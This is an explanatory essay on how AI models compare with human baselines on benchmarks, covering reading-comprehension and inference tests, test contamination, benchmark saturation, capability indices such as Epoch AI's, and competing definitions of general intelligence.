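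Hostile questions are still useful for finding weaknesses, since people could answer most of them and the machines of the day could not. But the size of that gap is weak evidence of how often a system would fail on questions from someone who just wants to know the answer. The tests on Reddit and Amazon text are better evidence, because nobody chose those questions to make a machine fail.

### Scores of current models

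The scores above on Amazon reviews and misleading sentences all come from systems of 2020 or earlier and should not be applied to current models. For ANLI, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reported scores in November 2026 for models that had no special training for the task and for older fine-tuned ones.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI, average of three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 56.1 |
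| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 71.8 | 77.9 |

The RoBERTa scores come from two versions of the model, and Grok answered only 400 items per task.

Later models have closed much of the gap on ANLI. All except Grok answered without first working through the problem, so most of these scores probably understate what current models can do. Grok still got 22 per cent of the items wrong. Bad labels can explain only a little of this, because the expert who examined ANLI in 2019 considered just 3 to 4 per cent of the items ambiguous or debatable.

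On SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the passage does not answer, some current models appear to be no better than people. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no training on SQuAD, on 10,000 of the benchmark's public validation questions. The models scored 85.2 and 86.7 on exact match. The human baseline is 86.8, although it comes from the hidden test set.

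Much of the shortfall comes from wording, because these models often paraphrase, whereas older systems copied a phrase from the passage. For example, "finding a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan" gets no credit if the accepted answer is "a round trip through all sites in Milan". When another language model judged whether such answers had the same meaning as an accepted one, Claude's score rose to 92.8 and Gemini's to 91.7.

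A model's official score depends heavily on whether it has learned SQuAD's conventions. Llama 3 8B, a far smaller model than Claude or Gemini, scored 56.9 without training on SQuAD. After fine-tuning, it scored 90.9, well above both of them, though it probably doesn't read better than they do.

The judge also reviewed answers that Claude and Gemini gave to questions labelled unanswerable, and accepted over 90 per cent of them as supported by the passage. This could mean that many of the labels are wrong, or that the same plausible phrases misled both the judge and the models. Sekharan and colleagues treat the result as disagreement with the labels, not as a count of errors.

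### Longer and messier texts

A SQuAD passage is one paragraph. Current models can take in whole books, and their remaining failures are easier to see there.

*Narrative World Model* (2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 4.8 on 176 questions about long works of fiction. Each question required several facts. The model answered every question correctly when it received only the chapters with the evidence, typically about 14,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). When it received all the chapters up to that point, typically 80,000 tokens, it got 85.2 per cent right. It had the evidence both times, so it made the extra errors because it failed to find or use that evidence in the longer text.

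Scores are much lower on very long documents. In *XL-DocBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 got 39.8 per cent of questions right when it read a document's extracted text in one pass. It could take in about 800,000 tokens, or very roughly 600,000 words, which would take a person around 40 hours to read. Models did fairly well at comparing facts once they had the right pages. They did worst when they had to keep track of a whole set of items, with best scores of 35.8 per cent on ranking questions and 30.8 per cent on questions about whether a list was complete.

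Models also still have trouble recognising when they should not answer. On questions that the document could not answer, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 66.8 per cent of the time, compared with 83.6 per cent for GPT-5.2. Claude performed best overall in a single pass but was also the most prone to guessing. SQuAD 2.0 tested for the same weakness in 2018, but a good score on its one-paragraph passages evidently does not mean that a model will avoid guessing on long documents.

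Online discussions are difficult for a different reason, because many people write in them and reply to each other out of order. On the long threads in *LongSocialBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 60.0 per cent without step-by-step reasoning and 66.7 per cent with it. GPT-5 reached 60.8 per cent with reasoning.

All of these scores measure models against an answer key rather than against people, so they show where models fail but not whether a human reader would do better. Most people might well do worse on a document that takes a working week to read. Newer models may also do better, as Claude Opus 4.6 was already two versions behind the model in the fiction test.

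### Test items in the training data

Language models learn from enormous amounts of public text, which may include the tests they are later given. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model may have been trained on the questions and answers themselves, whereas the overfitting that Miller and colleagues looked for occurs when people adjust a system after seeing its scores.

Miller and colleagues found three entries on the SQuAD leaderboard that had been deliberately trained on the benchmark's public development questions. Development and test scores matched closely for almost every system except these three, and the mismatch was visible only because Stanford keeps the test questions secret. Many newer results, including the 2026 scores on SQuAD 2.0 and MNLI, come from public questions, so they can't be checked this way.

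Contamination is hard to detect from a model's behaviour. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid one word in each test item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to supply it. On tasks with two sentences, it guessed 43 to 70 per cent of the words exactly. Some of this apparent memorisation may have been copying, because many of the hidden words also appeared in the other sentence. When the researchers hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23 to 35 per cent.

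OLMo's developers publish its training text, so the researchers could search the previous version's data for runs of 13 words from the test items. They found the passages for over 70 per cent of items in ANLI's first two rounds, most likely because these passages come from Wikipedia, but for only 21 per cent of MNLI items. They found long hypotheses for just 1 to 4 per cent of items on either test. This is a mild form of contamination, because a passage without its hypothesis does not reveal the label.

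Models were no better at answering items with missing or shuffled words when the passage had been in the training text. This is evidence against memory as the reason models can answer these items, but the search for passages in the training text would have missed reworded copies, and nobody outside the companies can search the training text of closed models like Grok. The comparison also did not measure how much memory might raise a score on intact items.

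A model can also score higher without having seen any test items. MNLI's training examples are public, and a model trained on them could learn the workers' habits, as a fine-tuned system does. This may be why the small OLMo 3 7B beats GPT-4o by seven points on MNLI but trails it by 20 on ANLI.

The obvious way to make sure a model hasn't seen the test questions is to write new ones after it has finished training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did this with Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026. But two language models wrote the hypotheses, and the researchers kept only items on which human volunteers agreed with the intended label, so the items were easier than MNLI's. Machine-written hypotheses can also give away the answer. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers can often label them without the premise, just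 as they can with hypotheses written by crowdworkers.

New questions do not ensure that a test measures reading if a model already knows the subject. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also used BioASQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical research that come with passages of evidence. They found no sign that the models had memorised the questions. Yet when they removed the passages, the models kept 64 to 89 per cent of their lead over guessing, most likely because they knew the medicine. A doctor might also answer correctly without the passages, and the score would then measure medical knowledge more than reading.

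## What the comparison shows about general capability

People who share the chart often treat it as evidence that AI as a whole is improving faster and faster. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Each test measures the ability it is named after.
2. The human baseline represents human ability.
3. The time machines take to pass a test measures how fast they are progressing in that ability.
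4. Shrinking times across tests show that general capability is growing faster.

Premises 1 to 3 support treating each line on the chart as a fair record of one ability, and premise 4 extends this to a claim about AI in general.

### The case for the argument

Machines passed the human score on all of the tests, which came from different research groups and covered speech, images, handwriting and text. A flaw in one test could explain one result, but explaining all the results this way would require a separate flaw in each test. Designers also kept making the tests harder, and machines still passed the human score on SuperGLUE in under two years. If machines pass harder tests in about the same time, they must be improving faster.

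Some evidence points to a general ability behind the scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gave each of 179 models a single capability number, which predicted scores fairly well on most of the 38 benchmarks studied. A model that does well on one test thus tends to do well on others, and progress on a few tests could be a reasonable sign of progress on many.

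### A test's name and what it measures

In 2024, the journal Nature published an article on benchmark results for reading comprehension, image classification and competition mathematics, under a headline saying that AI now beats humans at basic tasks. In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) replied that beating people on a benchmark named after a general ability is not the same as beating them at that ability. She calls such a name a "wishful mnemonic" because it expresses what the designers hoped to test.

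Mitchell gives four reasons why a test score can mislead. The model may have seen the test items during training, which is called contamination. It may use shortcuts. One system for classifying skin cancers relied partly on whether the photograph included a ruler, which was more common in pictures of malignant tumours. A model may also have trained on similar items and learned patterns that work only on items of that kind. Finally, a score may not predict practical performance for a machine the way it does for a person. Someone who can answer questions about a Wikipedia paragraph can probably follow a letter from a landlord, but nobody can assume this of a machine.

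When they published the chart, Kiela and colleagues similarly warned that benchmark tasks were poor stand-ins for the broad abilities researchers cared about, and that unintended patterns in the data made the tasks too easy. Some of their evidence is now out of date. They noted that GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, scored barely above chance on ANLI, the inference test written to fool machines. General models have since scored above 70 per cent on it.

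Mitchell's argument shows that a high score is not enough to establish an ability, but showing that the ability is missing takes further tests. Systems that matched human scores on Switchboard and SQuAD were well behind people when tested on family phone calls and Amazon reviews, respectively. Premise 1 is therefore false for speech recognition and reading comprehension in general, though it is much closer to the truth for transcribing calls between American strangers and finding phrases in Wikipedia paragraphs.

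Premise 2 fails because the human scores came from groups ranging from professional transcribers to briefly trained crowdworkers, and different groups got different scores on the same test. Premise 3 fails because the two spans differ by fifteen years because of when the tests appeared, not how fast machines improved.

### How times can shrink without faster progress

Even with perfect tests and human scores, shorter times would not be enough to show faster progress. Suppose that capability can be measured in points and that machines gain points at a steady rate. The time they take to pass a test is then:

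(human level − machine level at launch) / points gained per year

Machines that improve by 5 points a year take 15 years to match people if they start 75 points behind, but only two if they start 10 points behind. Test designers have good reason to prefer the smaller gap, because researchers learn little about which methods work when every system scores close to zero.

Progress can also speed up while the time AI takes to match human scores stays the same, if designers respond to faster progress by writing harder tests. These times alone therefore cannot show whether progress is accelerating. Nor do they fall steadily across the newer tests on the chart, since AI took longer to match human scores on SuperGLUE than on GLUE.

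### Evidence from thousands of benchmarks

Ott and colleagues studied 3,765 benchmarks, a far wider sample than the chart's. The benchmarks cover 947 tasks, with results from 2008 to mid-2021, but only about half had results from three or more dates. To compare the shapes of the curves, the researchers kept only series with at least five record scores spread over at least a year, and used a program to sort them into three groups.

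| Shape of the curve | Series | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early gains, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

Switchboard, with its long plateau, looks most like the last group. Ott and colleagues found no clear overall pattern and concluded that benchmark progress is rather unpredictable. However, they found that quick levelling off had become especially common in recent years, which fits the idea that AI is taking less time to match human scores. In language processing, gains were modest until 2018, and many of the large ones came in 2018 and 2019.

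But a curve can level off because machines have reached the highest possible score, because methods have stopped improving, or because researchers have lost interest. The study also compared each score with the best one achieved so far, not with a human score, so it doesn't show when machines passed human scores. Its data came from Papers with Code, which had only about a third of the record-setting results in a check of 20 datasets.

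### Benchmarks that no longer separate the best models

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks for language models. They found many of them in reports from major developers, where a benchmark had to appear at least five times to qualify. Their saturation index compares the best and fifth-best models:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

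When the gap between the two models is small compared with the expected random error, R is close to 0 and S is close to 1. The researchers counted 29 of the 60 benchmarks as highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7. The share was 42.9 per cent among benchmarks released in the past two years and 54.5 per cent among those more than five years old.

Many recent tests can no longer separate the leading models, but this is a snapshot of tests of different ages, so it does not show whether tests now saturate sooner than they used to. To find out, the researchers would need to know how many of the older tests were saturated when they were two years old. The difference between the age groups was also not statistically significant.

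The figure of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, they used the square root of the number of questions in place of the number itself, so a test of 10,000 questions counts as 100. If the best model scores 90 per cent on that test and the fifth-best 88 per cent, the index is 0.82, which is high. With the full 10,000, it would be practically zero. When the researchers used the full number for every benchmark, only 18.3 per cent stayed in the same category, although the order from least to most saturated changed little.

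Nor is the index a measure of human-level performance, since five models can have nearly identical scores far below the human score.

### From untrained to trained people on ImageNet

Researchers can also measure how long machines take to get from one level of human performance to a higher one on the same test. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) does this for image recognition. On ImageNet, a system gets five guesses at what a picture shows and is marked correct if any of them is right.

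For the untrained level, five people took the test and scored between 74 and 89 per cent, with a median of 81. For the trained level, AI Impacts used the better score, 94.9 per cent, of two people who had studied the categories. Machines passed the untrained level in 2012, with 84.7 per cent, and the trained level in 2015, with 95.5 per cent. According to AI Impacts, machines took more than 14 years to reach the untrained level and only three more to reach the trained one.

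The 14 years exaggerate the acceleration because they start in 1998 with an early image classifier, eleven years before the ImageNet pictures were released. Scores from the annual ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, improved much more steadily. The best error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 15.3 in 2012, and a system reached 4.5 per cent in 2015. Errors halved about every 2.3 years from 2010 to 2012 and every 1.7 years from 2012 to 2015.

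The choice of human level moves the passing date by three years. The untrained level is also very uncertain because the five people tested were the researchers or their friends, not a random sample. The machine that passed their median in 2012 still scored below the best of them.

### Which tests get onto the chart

The chart covers a few famous benchmarks out of thousands. Contextual AI chose well-known ones for its 2023 update, and research concentrates heavily on such tests. Ott and colleagues found that, among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22 per cent appeared in as many papers as all the others combined.

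There is only weak evidence that machines pass popular tests sooner, even though those tests attract more attempts. Akhtar and colleagues found that frequently cited benchmarks were more saturated, but the link was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for the benchmarks' age.

A bigger problem is that a list of passing times leaves out the tests AI has not yet passed. A list drawn up in 2023 could include a test from 1998 that took twenty years to pass, but any test on it from 2020 or later must have taken three years or less. The average time would therefore appear to fall for newer tests even if progress had not sped up. The chart partly avoids this bias by including tests on which AI had not reached the human score, such as BigBench-Hard in the 2023 version, but the bias remains when people quote only the passing times.

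Some abilities have no benchmark. In an earlier study, Ott and colleagues asked which tasks clinicians most wanted AI to take over. Help with documentation and administrative work was among the most urgent needs, but the researchers found no benchmarks for it.

Contextual AI says the curves in the 2023 update are less steep partly because the tests were harder and partly because researchers had begun testing models with only a few examples of the task, or none. The systems that passed SQuAD had trained on tens of thousands of its questions. A slower rise on the newer tests may therefore be a greater achievement, because the models were given far fewer examples.

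### Specialised and general systems

Microsoft's 2016 speech recogniser could only transcribe speech, not answer questions about it. BERT was more flexible, but developers had to fine-tune it for each task, and a copy trained to judge film reviews could not find answers in SQuAD passages. Current models can do both tasks from written instructions, without training on either.

The date when AI first matched human scores on a test does not show how well the same system could do on other tests. By the end of 2018, AI had matched people on Switchboard and SQuAD, but with entirely different systems. The chart would look the same if a single system had matched people on both, so it leaves out what may be the most important change since then, the development of single systems that can do many tasks.

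A list of top scores can hide how general a model is. On SQuAD 2.0, such a list would rank a small fine-tuned model, Llama 3 8B, above Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although those two can do far more.

When one model does well on many tests, its results are also harder to attribute to the quirks of any single test. A system fine-tuned on SQuAD could gain points by learning the habits of the crowdworkers who wrote the questions, but knowing those habits would not help it write software or solve equations. The evidence is still not conclusive, because current models may have seen many of the tests in training, and developers deliberately train them on whole classes of problems.

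It has also become harder to say what is being tested. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, recommends testing the whole system, including built-in tools, because that is what people use. The framework acknowledges the drawback that a model seems more intelligent when it has better tools, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

### Putting many tests on one scale

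Ho and colleagues, from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, wanted to compare models that had never taken the same test. They assumed that a model's score depends on its capability C, the test's difficulty D and a slope α, which is larger when the questions are of similar difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88 per cent, and one a unit below scores 12 per cent. A computer program found the values that best fitted 1,324 published scores. Unlike in the chart, passing a hard test counts for more than passing an easy one, because the method estimates each test's difficulty.

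Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe what a model can do. Claude models did better than their number predicted on a software test and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index allows a much more direct test of whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures and checked which best predicted later results. The measures were the index, a set of mathematics tests, a machine learning test called WeirdML, and the length of task that models can complete, as measured by the nonprofit evaluator METR.

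Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best explanation was a jump in late 2024, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. The jump came when reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, or because it had too little data from before the change.

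With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year on the index, compared with 6 for earlier models. At the faster rate, machines would close a 28-point gap in two years instead of almost five. But the size of the speed-up depends on how the data are divided. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found a 90 per cent speed-up starting in April 2024.

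There is good evidence that progress has accelerated, but it comes from a different period than the steep lines for SQuAD and GLUE, which ended in 2018 and 2019. It is also mostly about mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check automatically, which makes these fields well suited to training by trial and error. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

### Adding people to the scale

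Ho and colleagues' scale includes only AI models, so it does not show how they compare with people. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to fix this by adding groups of people to the scale, treating each group as another model.

| Human group | Position on the scale | When the best models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
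| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Not passed in this data |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the strongest model in this data, at 2.81. If models kept improving at the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues measured, later ones would have reached the expert committee's level within about four months.

These results cover only technical and scientific tests. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab left out 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense that people find easy. When it included them, the average human ranked above the domain experts. Ordinary people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which counted as difficult because machines found them hard, while the skilled generalists had mostly taken science tests. Most groups also had only two to four scores.

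Someone who can solve a hard chemistry problem can almost certainly also say where a dropped object will land. A model may solve the chemistry problem but get the simpler question wrong, so even with more data, no single scale would correctly rank tasks by difficulty for both people and machines.

### Rating the demands of each question

ADeLe, short for Annotated-Demand-Levels, uses 18 scales instead of one. They cover abilities such as logical and spatial reasoning, as well as knowledge of particular fields. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. In most fields, a level 3 question requires high school knowledge, and a level 5 question requires graduate-level knowledge. A model's score on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right.

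The ratings also show that many benchmarks, especially those meant to test reasoning, require abilities outside their stated subject or leave out some that they are supposed to cover. This systematic check of the questions supports Mitchell's point about names.

On the scales where a comparison was possible, models overtook a 13- or 14-year-old student at about the top fifth in 2023 or 2024. The scores of the 21 models rated so far rose in a nearly straight line on most scales, without the acceleration in Epoch AI's index. This is fairly weak evidence against a speed-up, because no question is rated above level 5, which the best models have already passed, and the sample includes no Claude models. The questions are also all text, so the scales don't measure how well models transcribe a phone call.

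### Defining general intelligence by its parts

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both range and level of ability. The paper divides intelligence into ten areas, each worth 10 points, based on a long-established theory of human mental abilities.

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
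|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

This definition of general intelligence allots 4 of its 100 points to speech recognition and 3 to reading comprehension, so the two abilities in the comparison make up only 7 per cent of the total. GPT-5 got full marks on both, but those marks depend on how demanding the tasks are. One reading task is to find a battery's warranty period in a document, and one speech task is to transcribe a TED talk, which is much easier than transcribing a noisy meeting.

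The equal weights are a choice rather than an empirical finding. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the use of an arithmetic mean at all, because strengths in some areas can make up for serious weaknesses in others. GPT-5 would also total 57 if it had scored 5.7 in every area, but it would be a very different system. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero because it scored nothing for storing long-term memories. In practice, this weakness means that the model cannot remember what a user taught it the day before.

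*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes testing ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and reporting what percentage of a representative group of adults the system outperforms on each, without combining the results into a total. A system that beat half of the group on all ten would probably do well in many real situations, but one that did so on nine and did very badly on the tenth would still fail at some tasks that most people can do.

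The framework would measure general capability much better than the chart does, but in March 2026 it was still a plan. Its published profiles describe imaginary systems, and its authors do not consider existing benchmarks good enough to profile real ones. Tests of attention, learning, social cognition and awareness of one's own thinking are especially scarce.

### The OECD's five levels

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rates AI on nine scales, including language, problem solving, vision and handling objects. Each scale has five levels, described in terms non-specialists can understand. On the language scale, a level 1 system matches keywords, while a level 5 system understands tone and humour, can learn any language from a small amount of data, and keeps learning as it is used.

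The OECD rated the most advanced language models at about level 3 in language and the Siri voice assistant at level 2, partly because Siri relied on training for specific tasks. It rated ChatGPT-4o at level 2 in social interaction, since the model has no body or lasting identity and detects social cues poorly.

Written descriptions can cover abilities that benchmarks don't test, but they depend on expert judgement and quickly go out of date. The OECD's ratings are from the time of GPT-4o, which scored about 129 on Epoch AI's index. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* listed GPT-6 Astra at 166. The OECD described language models as brittle at problem solving and closer to level 1 in the kinds of problems they could handle, which is clearly no longer true.

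### What models can do in late 2026

The leading models can read and write, program, interpret images and solve research-level mathematics problems without fine-tuning for each task. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated in April 2026 that the best model could complete software and research tasks that would take a person about 17 hours. The equivalent figure in 2019 was two seconds. METR considers its estimates above 16 hours less reliable.

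Models now also help develop their successors. In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but said the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

No single model is best at everything. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on Epoch AI's index in September and set a record of 170 on the mathematics version. On the software engineering version, it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Both models are far more capable than GPT-5, so GPT-5's total of 57 out of 100 is no longer a fair estimate of what the best models can do. It is unclear how much they have improved at remembering new information, where GPT-5 scored zero, because the index does not measure it separately.
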